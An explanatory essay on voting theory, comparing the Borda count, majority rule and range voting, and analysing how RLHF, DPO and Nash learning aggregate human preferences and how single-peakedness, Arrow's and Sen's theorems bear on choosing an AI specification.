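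One voter who ranks A two places above B therefore cancels two voters who each rank B one place above A, as in the Borda count. Maskin points out that his conditions together imply this comparison between people, though no single condition involves one. But this doesn't show that voters who rank two options twice as far apart care twice as much.

Ranking consistency matters only with three candidates. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), Gendler constructed rules for three candidates that meet modified IIA and the other main conditions but differ from the Borda count. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), Gendler proved that with four or more candidates, only the Borda count satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and Pareto. The proof also covers a finite number of voters, a case that Maskin had left open.

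### Two ways around Arrow's theorem

This result doesn't contradict the 2008 theorem on the robustness of majority rule, because the two relax different conditions of Arrow's theorem. The 2008 theorem keeps IIA but restricts which preference profiles are allowed, while the later one allows all profiles but weakens IIA.

When voters hold only the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox, the Borda count satisfies one version of IIA and fails another. Maskin notes that it satisfies IIA, by which he now means Arrow's version, in which the list of options stays fixed. It still fails Nash's version, as the earlier example with groups of 35%, 33% and 32% shows. The 2008 theorem uses Nash's version, so Maskin's remark doesn't contradict its conclusion that no rule works well on that domain.

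Maskin still recommends majority rule for political elections. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) prefer it to plurality rule, runoff voting and ranked-choice voting because it respects the will of the majority, favours compromise and keeps opinions about a third candidate from deciding a contest between two others. They don't list the Borda count among these alternatives. In his paper on the Borda count, Maskin allows that the intensity of preferences may have no place in elections but says it is central to welfare economics, where the options are policies. These positions are consistent, because one can want citizens to have an equal say in an election and still want a policy to help those who need it most.

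Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) also favors the Borda count for elections, arguing that it performs well because it uses more information than first choices or pairwise votes. But voters can misreport their rankings. In Maskin's first profile, x wins although 55 of every 100 voters rank y first. Suppose those 55 report y, z, x instead of their true ranking, y, x, z. Then y wins with 210 points, against 200 for z and 190 for x. The winner is the same if only slightly more than 35 of the 55 misreport.

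In *Elections and Strategic Voting*, an undated talk on joint work with Dasgupta, Maskin says that majority rule is in one sense the reasonable rule least vulnerable to strategic voting if independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is required. If it isn't, majority rule shares that position with the Borda count. The two rules resist strategic voting for different sets of voter preferences. Maskin's 2024 paper cites a result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, with three options, the Borda count is strategy-proof essentially only when voters' rankings are limited to the three in a Condorcet cycle. With those rankings, majority rule can fail to produce a winner.

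### Asking voters how strongly they feel

In range voting, voters express intensity directly by grading each option. In the opening example, suppose members of the majority honestly give x a 10 and y a 9, and members of the minority give x a 1 and y a 10. Then y wins by 949 points to 559. Range voting also satisfies Nash's version of IIA, as Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge. Removing an option doesn't change the other totals, as long as voters don't regrade the remaining options.

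The campaign page cites its author's simulations, which compared voting systems by Bayesian regret, the average welfare a group loses by not electing the best candidate. In all 720 scenarios, range voting reportedly did better than every other system tested, whether voters were honest, strategic or poorly informed. These are an advocate's own results, and they assume that different people's welfare can be added up, so they shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that.

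That doubt is one of Maskin's reasons for using rankings. If someone claims to prefer x to y, we can offer them both and see which they take. He knows of no comparable test for how much they prefer it. We could offer lotteries, for example by asking how likely x would have to be, in a gamble between x and z, for them to give up a certain y. But the answer also reflects their attitude to risk, and Maskin doubts that this should affect a choice between options that involve no uncertainty.

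Voters can also exaggerate. If 49 of the 51 members of the majority lower their grade for y from 9 to 1, x wins by 559 points to 557. x also wins under majority rule, but here it would have lost if fewer of them had exaggerated. With only two options, range voting gives some voters a reason to lie, while majority rule and the Borda count do not.

Dasgupta and Maskin's proof that a strategy-proof, decisive rule can use only rankings extends this point to every rule based on grades. Suppose two profiles contain the same rankings but different intensities, and the rule elects x in one and y in the other. If we switch voters from their first intensities to their second, one group with the same ranking at a time, the winner must change at some step. The voters who switched at that step all agree on whether the winner before that step or the one after it is better, so they would gain by reporting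 whichever intensities elect the one they prefer.

A rule can resist some exaggeration by using medians instead of totals. Under majority judgment, a method proposed by Balinski and Laraki, the option with the highest median grade wins. With the honest grades above, x has a median of 10 and y has a median of 9, so x wins. The majority no longer needs to exaggerate, but the result doesn't reflect how much stronger the minority's preference is.

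According to the campaign page's reply, majority rule also has a problem with strategic voting. If every voter ranks one of the two front-runners first and the other last, a front-runner wins even if a third candidate is the true Condorcet winner. The example is correct, but voting this way is a poor strategy, because more than half of the voters prefer the third candidate to the front-runner who wins and could have elected that candidate by voting honestly.

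### Groups that always lose

A minority can lose every vote, even when it cares no more strongly than the majority. Suppose a town has 60 residents in the north and 40 in the south, and it holds a separate vote on the location of each of ten road repairs. If everyone wants every repair on their own side, the north gets all ten.

Maximizing total welfare doesn't necessarily help the south. If each repair is worth 1 to every resident on the side where it is made, giving all ten to the north is worth 600 in total, while giving four to the south is worth 6 × 60 + 4 × 40 = 520. The objection to giving the north all ten is then about fairness between the groups. If the four southern repairs were worth 2 to each southerner, the split would be worth 680, so it would be better for total welfare as well as fairer.

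A minority can lose every time even when there are no majority cycles. If the same two members of a three-person committee always agree, there is never a cycle, but the third member loses every disagreement. Under the median rule, members whose peaks are always at the same end of the axis can also be far from the result every time, however much they care.

The usual protections are constitutional rights and supermajority requirements. If the town needed two-thirds of the votes to change its repair plan, the 40 southerners could block any change. But a supermajority rule protects whoever likes the existing plan. If that plan already sent every repair to the north, the southerners couldn't change it.

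Another approach is budget voting, which Dasgupta and Maskin mention. Each voter divides a fixed number of votes among the candidates. The town could use the same idea across issues by giving each resident ten votes to divide among the ten repairs. If northerners spread theirs evenly, each repair gets 60 northern votes. The southerners could then win four repairs by putting 100 of their 400 votes on each. But northerners who guessed which four could outvote them, so both sides would have to predict each other's votes.

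### How many voters rank the majority winner low?

Single-peaked preferences do limit how many people can be unhappy with the majority winner, at least as far as rankings can show. Mahajne and Volij (2018), in *Condorcet Winners and Social Acceptability*, call an option socially acceptable if at least as many voters rank it in the better half of the list as in the worse half. (With an odd number of options, the middle place counts as neither.) Every profile has such an option, but the Condorcet winner may not be one:

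| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Half containing a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | Better |
| 2 | a, c, b, d | Better |
| 3 | c, d, a, b | Worse |
| 4 | c, b, a, d | Worse |
| 5 | b, d, a, c | Worse |

Option a beats each of the others by three votes to two, but three of the five voters rank it in the bottom half of their lists. Only b and c are socially acceptable.

Mahajne and Volij prove that this can't happen if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose there are six options on the axis and the Condorcet winner is the second from the left. A voter's best three options must be neighbours on the axis, and any three neighbours include exactly one of the second and fifth options. So the second option is among a voter's best three exactly when they prefer it to the fifth. At least half of the voters do, because a Condorcet winner never loses a head-to-head vote. The same reasoning works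 for other positions and other numbers of options, with a small adjustment when the number is odd.

The result also holds for single-crossing preferences, and *Condorcet winners and social acceptability* (Mahajne and Volij), the journal version of the paper, extends it to single-dipped preferences. When preferences are unrestricted, an option is still socially acceptable if it beats each of the others by a large enough margin. With four options, at least two-thirds of the vote in each comparison is enough. With m options, the threshold is (3m − 4)/(4m − 4), which approaches three-quarters as m grows.

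Even with the guarantee, almost half of the voters can rank the winner near the bottom. Suppose the committee with peaks at 0, 10, 20, 80 and 90 can choose any multiple of 10 from 0 to 90, and each member prefers budgets closer to their peak. Three members rank the winner, 20, in their top half, but the other two rank it eighth out of ten. Those two would give the same rankings whether they found a budget of 20 mildly disappointing or disastrous.

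## Does training on human feedback select the majority winner?

Training on human feedback doesn't always select the majority winner, the response that beats every alternative in a pairwise majority vote. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Under idealised conditions, RLHF ranks responses by the Borda count, so it can favour a different response from the majority winner, even when preferences are single-peaked. Some modified versions of RLHF do select the majority winner.

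### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF has three steps. First, human annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Second, developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. Third, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If responses y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the model predicts that the share of people who prefer y is

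p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The model predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, 73% preferring y when y's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. If the predicted share preferring y is p and the true share is s, the loss is −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals s. Developers choose the rewards that minimise the total loss over all comparisons.

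Fitting one score per response makes sense if everyone has the same standard of quality and sometimes makes mistakes in applying it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people disagree about quality itself, fitting one score also settles whose view prevails. The reward model then works as a voting rule, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

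The third step trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. When β is large, even a small lead in reward can make one response much more likely than the others.

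### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Suppose developers know the true share of people who prefer one response to the other in every pair, can give each response any reward, and draw the two responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted rewards then rank responses by their Borda scores. Here, a response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from the pool, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

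The proof starts with a single pair, y and z. As the reward gap r(y) − r(z) increases, the loss changes at a rate of p − s, where p is the predicted share preferring y to z and s is the true share. Raising r(y) increases the gap between y and every other response, so at the minimum these rates must average to zero. Therefore, y's average predicted share against the pool equals its average true share, which is its Borda score.

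Suppose y has a higher reward than y′. The formula then predicts a larger share for y than for y′ against every response in the pool, so y has a higher average predicted share and therefore a higher Borda score. Responses with equal rewards have equal Borda scores, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score.

Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Anderson and colleagues stated its link to the Borda count in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated that link for RLHF in 2024.

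The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats DPO as equivalent to RLHF in a similar idealised setting.

### A majority winner that training misses

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours:

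| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | Red, green, blue |
| 3 | Blue, red, green |

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red gets two votes against blue and five against green, for a total of seven. Blue gets six votes in total and green gets two, so red has the highest Borda score.

If the three colours are equally common in the comparisons, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. They don't reproduce any of the three results:

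| Contest | True share for the first colour | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |

The errors cancel out for each colour. Red's true shares against green and blue add up to 140%, and so do its predicted shares. The fit has to give red a high score to account for its unanimous win over green, so it wrongly predicts that red also beats blue.

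If the language model originally chose each colour a third of the time, training with β = 1 would make it choose red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With β = 10, it would choose red about 95% of the time.

These preferences are single-peaked on the axis green, red, blue. Two people have their peak at red and three at blue, so blue is the median peak and, by Black's theorem, the majority winner. Single-peakedness guarantees that a majority winner exists, but not that this kind of training finds it.

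Red wins only because green is in the comparisons. Without green, the fitted reward would rank blue first, since the annotators prefer blue to red by three to two. Even with green included, red gets the highest reward only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and blue gets it if green's share is smaller. Because the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), developers can change the winner by changing which responses they ask people to compare.

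Language models make this problem more likely because they often give the same answer in many different wordings. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the rewards of others. Procaccia and colleagues also propose giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones. This requires a measure of how similar two responses are, and the choice of measure affects the result.

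Whether the preference for red is a mistake depends on what the group wants. Maskin would see some evidence of intensity of preference in these rankings, since the two people who prefer red put green between red and blue, while the other three rank blue and red next to each other. But his argument assumes that we have no reason to expect any option to be worth more than the others. In RLHF, the options are usually samples from a language model, so the number ranked between two responses depends partly on what that model tends to write.

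The Borda count also favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that divide opinion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this could help explain why some trained models seem to give "the safe average". That is a plausible prediction of the theory, but deliberate safety training could have the same effect.

### Taking a majority vote first

Developers can make the reward follow majorities by asking several people to compare each pair of responses, keeping only the majority's choice, and fitting the reward to those results. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have used such majority labels, treating the minority's choices as noise.

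The reward then ranks responses by the number of contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none. A strict Condorcet winner comes first under this rule because it wins every contest, while each rival loses at least one. The ranking also doesn't depend on how common each response is in the pool, as long as developers compare every pair.

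A drawback of the Copeland rule is that it counts a 51% majority as much as a unanimous one. It can also leave ties. In the Condorcet paradox, each of the three options wins one contest, so all three get the same reward.

Many datasets contain only one person's choice for each pair. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates many principles of social choice. Their result, as summarised by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, is that RLHF selects the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

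This result and the Borda result can refer to different majorities, so they need not conflict. With one label per pair, every recorded contest is unanimous, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same ranking. A response that wins all its recorded contests gets the highest reward. But each label is one person's choice, which may differ from what most people would have chosen.

Suppose a different, randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs in the colour example. Red always beats green, but blue beats each of them only 60% of the time. The reward therefore puts blue first 36% of the time and red first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the colours tie.

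If many people labelled the same pair, or if the reward model learned from many similar pairs, their choices would average out to the true population shares, and the reward would move back towards the Borda ranking. So the single-evaluator result shows that RLHF is consistent with the labels it has, but not that it selects the population's majority winner.

Even a perfect count of the labels reflects only the people who provided them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model reflects a mix of their preferences instead of society's.

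### When the reward model cannot fit every response

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. It must rely on features they share with responses people have compared, so it can't give each response whatever score best fits the comparisons. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) analyses how such differences affect the use of voting theorems.

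This restriction can make the reward violate even a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model knows only two things about each response, and its reward must be a weighted sum of them:

| Response | Extra length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | 10 | −1 |

Everyone values politeness a little but cares more about length. Sixty per cent of people like long responses and rank these four D, C, A, B. The other 40% like short ones and rank them A, B, C, D. Everyone prefers A to B, because they are equally long and A is slightly more polite.

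If people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward is about 0.029 times the extra length minus 0.19 times the politeness. It therefore ranks B above A, even though everyone prefers A.

The reason is that C and D both beat A and B with 60% of the vote. If length explained this, D should win by much more than C, since it has ten times as much extra length. The fit instead attributes part of these wins to the other feature C and D share, their lack of politeness. The unanimous vote for A over B has the opposite effect, but only a small one, because A and B differ so little in politeness.

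*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of loss functions including the one above, a linear reward reverses a unanimous choice for some features and preferences. Halpern and colleagues restate this general result. An unrestricted reward could not reverse a unanimous choice, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score.

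Most reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward function and also found a remedy. According to Dong and colleagues, a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both unanimity and agreement with pairwise majorities. These theorems show that failures are possible, but not how often they happen in real systems.

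### Learning without a reward

No reward can represent a majority cycle, because scores always put the options in order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every pairwise majority exactly when there is no cycle. But the Bradley–Terry fit may not produce those scores, as the colour example shows.

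Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not using scores. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then set up a game between two language models. Each produces a response, and the model whose response people are predicted to prefer wins. The aim is to find a policy (a set of probabilities for the possible responses) that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

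If there is a strict Condorcet winner and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the only solution is to produce the winning response every time. In the colour example, a policy that always chooses blue gets 60% of the vote against red or green. Any policy that sometimes chooses another colour loses to it on average.

If there is no Condorcet winner and no pairwise contest is tied, the solution is a lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it is the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed. In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two.

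For example, in the earlier cycle with groups of 35%, 33% and 32%, x beats y by 34 percentage points, y beats z by 36, and z beats x by 30. The lottery chooses x with probability 36%, y with 30% and z with 34%. Against this lottery, any other policy wins exactly half the time. RLHF would instead give x, the Borda winner, the highest reward, and strong optimisation would make the model choose x almost every time.

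Such lotteries preserve minority preferences, as Liu and colleagues argue, but only in a limited sense. When there is a majority winner, Nash learning always chooses it, even if 49% of the population prefers another option. When there isn't, the lottery can choose only from the Smith set, whose members beat every option outside it, and may leave out some of those members. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, all four responses belong to the Smith set, but the lottery gives a third of the probability to each of three and none to the fourth.

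Maximal lotteries do better than the Borda count when the list of responses changes. If an exact copy of a response is added, the original and the copy together get the same probability the original had alone. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can affect the lottery, no matter how similar it is to the original.

In practice, Nash learning penalises moving away from the original model, so its result lies between the maximal lottery and the original model's behaviour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report controlled experiments in which their approach followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard RLHF. The 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for economics still describes some of the work linking alignment to Nash learning and maximal lotteries as preprint-level rather than settled practice.

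### Do more responses mean more cycles?

A language model can produce far more responses than any election has candidates. Liu and colleagues prove two results for the case where the number of responses, n, grows while the number of annotators stays fixed at three or more.

One result is that the probability of at least one cycle anywhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as happening when the number of annotators grows, but the theorem is about the number of responses.

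A majority winner can exist even when there is a cycle among the options it beats, so the other result concerns the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. This chance also falls towards zero, but more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls at the rates described earlier for equally likely rankings, such as n^(−1/2) with three annotators.

Liu and colleagues extend them to the Luce model, where some responses can be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks a favourite with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The theorem assumes that annotators do this independently and that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights stays bounded as the number of responses grows. It still holds if more than half of the annotators follow the model and the rest have arbitrary rankings.

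Even a clearly superior response will usually lose to at least one rival. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and all the others have a weight of 1. A random annotator prefers it to any given rival with probability 10/11, or about 91%. With three annotators, there is a 2.3% chance that at least two prefer the rival, so we would expect about two of 100 rivals to beat it.

But these defeats happen only because the sample has three people. In the full population, the superior response beats every other response with 91% of the vote. The Luce model's pairwise shares follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a population that fits the model has no majority cycles. With enough annotators and a fixed list of responses, the cycles would disappear, except among responses with equal weights.

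The theorem therefore shows that a small panel's majorities become unreliable when the list of responses is very long, but leaves open whether the public has a majority winner. Its assumptions also exclude the kind of structure that prevents cycles. If the rankings were single-peaked, for example, an odd number of annotators would have a majority winner however long the list was.

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how often people's preferences between AI responses form majority cycles. To measure this, researchers would need several people to compare every pair in the same set of responses, but training data usually cover only a few of the possible pairs.

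Dong and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Using ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, they measured how far the pooled preferences were from any that a Bradley–Terry reward could produce. This gap grew as the reward model distinguished the items in more detail, because a cruder model treats different items as the same and so hides some of the disagreements about them.

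Such a gap doesn't measure how common cycles are, though. The colour example has no cycle, yet no reward can reproduce its three vote shares. The results suggest that real preferences often don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, but a majority winner could still almost always exist.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues judge these methods by average welfare instead of majority support. They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and that people compare responses with some randomness. A person who values response y more than response z by d picks y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−ηd)), where η measures how consistently people choose what they value more. If η is 5, a person picks the response they value more 99% of the time when d is 1, and 62% of the time when d is 0.1.

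This randomness gives strong preferences more influence. Suppose x is worth 0.1 more than y to 60% of people, and y is worth 1 more than x to the other 40%. With η at 5, y wins about 62% of the comparisons. So even a method that always follows the majority of labels may not choose what most people prefer.

The labels still don't contain enough information to maximise welfare. Suppose about 20% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With η at 5, the minority's strong support for a exactly offsets the majority's weak opposition, so every pair splits evenly. The average value of a is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each other response, but no rule can identify a as the best response from one comparison per person.

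To measure this kind of loss, Gölz and colleagues use distortion, the best possible average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5 and close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this limit, even with a bound on how far the language model may move from its original behaviour. Its policy gets at least half the vote against any permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average value, and this limits how much worse it can be.

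RLHF has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. Without a limit on how far the language model may move, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 6.4 when η is 5. For large η, its worst case is at least about η, twice that of Nash learning. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

The exponential case arises when people mostly compare responses with one that the language model can hardly ever produce. The reward then accurately predicts how other responses do against that one, but it can misrank the others. A model that has to choose among them may pick a much worse response. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the original model, which would remove this mismatch.

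All these figures are worst cases for a single prompt, assuming unlimited data and a language model that can learn any policy. They don't measure how much welfare real systems lose. The guarantees also depend on people choosing with some randomness. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, however slight the difference, the Borda count and every rule that selects Condorcet winners would have unlimited distortion.

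Asking each person for more than one comparison could help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is in the population. Developers could then train the model for whichever measure of welfare they choose.

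## Can these results help to choose one specification for an AI system?

The results can help a developer choose one setting at a time, but they don't guarantee that majority rule will give one answer when people compare whole specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. People's preferences about a single setting, such as how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions, may well be single-peaked. If so, the median of people's preferred settings beats every alternative in a majority vote and is hard to manipulate. A full specification covers many settings, and researchers know very little about how people's views on one setting relate to their views on others.

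### What would people vote on?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They point out that someone must first define the options, which are much less obvious for an AI system than for an election.

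Voting on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, would not work. Nobody can tell from these numbers how a model will behave, so people have no preferences about them to count.

People can compare single responses much more easily, which is why RLHF uses them. But responses to the same prompt can differ in length, tone and content, so there is usually no obvious axis to order them on. The result for one prompt also doesn't settle what the system should do with the next. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that each option could instead be a set of probabilities, one for each response, because always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out one side's considerations. But people may find it hard to compare sets of probabilities.

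Written principles are readable, and each one covers many prompts. If people can accept or reject each of 20 principles, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible specifications. Nobody could rank them all, but a separate vote on each principle has only two options, so a majority cycle can't occur within it. The difficulty is that the separate results may not fit together. Suppose three people agree that an assistant should give doses if its advice is accurate enough and patients will follow it safely, but not otherwise:

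| Voter | Is the advice accurate enough? | Will patients follow it safely? | Should the assistant give doses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for giving doses and rejects the conclusion.

Black's theorem is most useful for a principle that comes in degrees, because the degrees provide an axis.

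### A scale for medical caution

Suppose a developer wants to choose how cautious an assistant is with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0, the assistant answers every question in full, including doses, and adds no warnings. At 100, it only tells the user to see a doctor. In between, higher numbers mean fewer details and more warnings.

Most people plausibly have a favourite setting and like others less the further they lie from it on either side. If 1,001 people have favourites spread evenly between 30 and 50, the median is 40. If an organised group of 50 then joins the panel and all report 100, the median rises only to about 40.5, and no other reports from the group could raise it further. The average rises to about 43. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point about ratings of single responses.

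The median also doesn't depend on how the developer numbers the settings. If the developer stretched the upper half of the scale without changing the order of the settings, the same policy would win, but the average might select a different one.

Preferences might still not be single-peaked. A nurse might want the assistant to give full dosing information or, failing that, to say nothing, because a vague answer could mislead patients. This nurse ranks the middle of the scale last. If only a few people think this way, a majority cycle can occur only if at least one pairwise vote is close. If many do, the median may lose to one of the extremes.

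A single number may also cover several questions. Someone might want a setting of 20 for headaches and 90 for drug interactions. If the developer lets people vote on these separately, the choice has two dimensions instead of one.

### Adding a second setting

Suppose the developer also wants to set the assistant's deference to users. At 0 it keeps its defaults whatever users say, and at 100 it drops any warning or restriction on request. Three groups of equal size have these ideals:

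| Group | Caution | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 20 |

The median caution is 50 and the median deference is 40. If each group prefers packages closer to its ideal, the distances show how it would vote between this package and two others:

| Caution, deference | Distance for A | Distance for B | Distance for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 36.1 |
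| 40, 50 | 22.4 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| 65, 55 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 38.1 |

Groups A and B prefer the second package to the first, B and C prefer the third to the second, and A and C prefer the first to the third. So a majority winner is no longer guaranteed, as is generally the case in two dimensions.

The developer could still take the median of each setting. Nobody would gain by lying if what people want on one setting doesn't depend on the other. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls such preferences separable and warns that people's preferences about AI systems often aren't. For example, a very helpful response may have to carry some risk of harm.

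Caution and deference probably aren't separable either. Some people would accept a very cautious default only if users could switch it off, so they can't say how much caution they want until they know the result on deference. Voting on deference first would give them that result, but people might then misreport what they want on deference to influence the later vote on caution.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a democratic specification?

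Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses two impossibility theorems to argue that no democratic procedure can align one AI system with everyone through RLHF.

The first is Arrow's theorem. Mishra concludes from it that there is no unique voting rule for combining feedback democratically, so developers could produce different models even if their reviewers had the same preferences. An example in the paper has three groups of reviewers:

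| Share of reviewers | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30% | x, y, z |
| 45% | y, z, x |
| 25% | z, x, y |

Plurality rule picks y. Ranked-choice voting eliminates z and then picks x by 55% to 45%. (Mishra swaps these two results, but they do differ.) Mishra therefore wants developers to publish the voting rule they use. This proposal is sensible regardless of Arrow's theorem, because common rules can disagree even when there is a majority winner.

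Arrow's theorem is weaker evidence against a democratic specification than Mishra suggests. It assumes that voters may have any ranking, a condition missing from Mishra's list of Arrow's axioms. The reviewers in the example hold the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox. If preferences about medical caution are single-peaked instead, majority rule can avoid the theorem's impossibility result.

This reply works only if someone shows that people's preferences are restricted in this way. A survey could show this for a single scale. The two-dimensional example gives little reason to expect such a restriction for a specification with many settings.

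### Can everyone decide about their own conversations?

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem that Sen published in 1970. Sen showed that no procedure can do all three of the following:

- work for any preferences
- never choose an option when everyone prefers another
- let at least two people each decide between some pair of options that differ only in a matter private to them.

Mishra infers that a democratic process can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one reviewer, but the example given doesn't produce a contradiction. In it, an AI system can call a political party "fascist", "not fascist" or "too complicated to classify". Reviewer A ranks "complicated" first, then "fascist", then "not fascist". Reviewer B ranks "not fascist" first, then "complicated", then "fascist". If B's preference decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", as Mishra proposes, "not fascist"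 can win, because it is B's favourite and so there is no other output that both reviewers prefer to it.

Sen's example, which the Stanford chapter retells, concerns who should read a scandalous book. We can adapt it to an assistant that might make crude jokes to Paul only, to Lena only, or to neither. Paul ranks "neither" first, "Paul only" second and "Lena only" last, because he would rather put up with the jokes himself than let Lena enjoy them. Lena ranks "Paul only" first, "Lena only" second and "neither" last, because she likes the jokes but thinks Paul needs them more.

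If Paul decides about his own conversations, "neither" defeats "Paul only". If Lena decides about hers, "Lena only" defeats "neither". But both prefer "Paul only" to "Lena only", so every option is ruled out.

Single-peaked preferences don't solve this problem, because both rankings are already single-peaked when the options are ordered neither, Paul, Lena. The problem would go away under a different restriction, that Paul and Lena care only about their own conversations. Each could then choose their own setting and get what they wanted.

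The Stanford chapter calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy" and describes them as very common with AI. Some are hard to dismiss, such as not wanting strangers to get instructions for building a bomb. So whether Sen's theorem is a serious obstacle depends on the behaviour. It gives little reason to worry about letting people choose how long their answers are, but it applies to behaviour that other people have strong views about.

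### How many dimensions does the disagreement have?

There is very little evidence on this. The closest is *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which modelled the preferences of 2,387 people over language model responses. It described each response by 15 features and estimated how much each person liked or disliked each one.

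They chose 15 features to make the results easier to explain and don't claim that 15 are enough, so the number doesn't measure how many dimensions people disagree on. Most of the disagreement might lie along two or three combinations of these features, or it might involve something that none of them captures.

Some people in the study wanted more of a feature and others wanted less. In two other datasets, on allocating donated kidneys and distributing food to charities, people mostly agreed on whether more of a feature was better but differed in how much each feature mattered to them. So results from one kind of decision may not carry over to another.

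For a more direct test, researchers could ask a large panel to rank several versions of the same policy. They could then look for majority cycles and calculate the largest share of the panel whose rankings are single-peaked on the same axis, as List and colleagues did for other issues. No published study seems to have done this for an AI specification.

### Public input to written principles

Two large developers have consulted the public about their principles. Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises responses according to a written list of principles, and AI judgements based on the list replace some human comparisons. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried to base such a list on public opinion. According to *C3AI* (2025), they asked members of the public to propose guidelines and vote on them.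 They then used the votes to select some guidelines, grouped and rewrote these by hand, and trained a model on the result.

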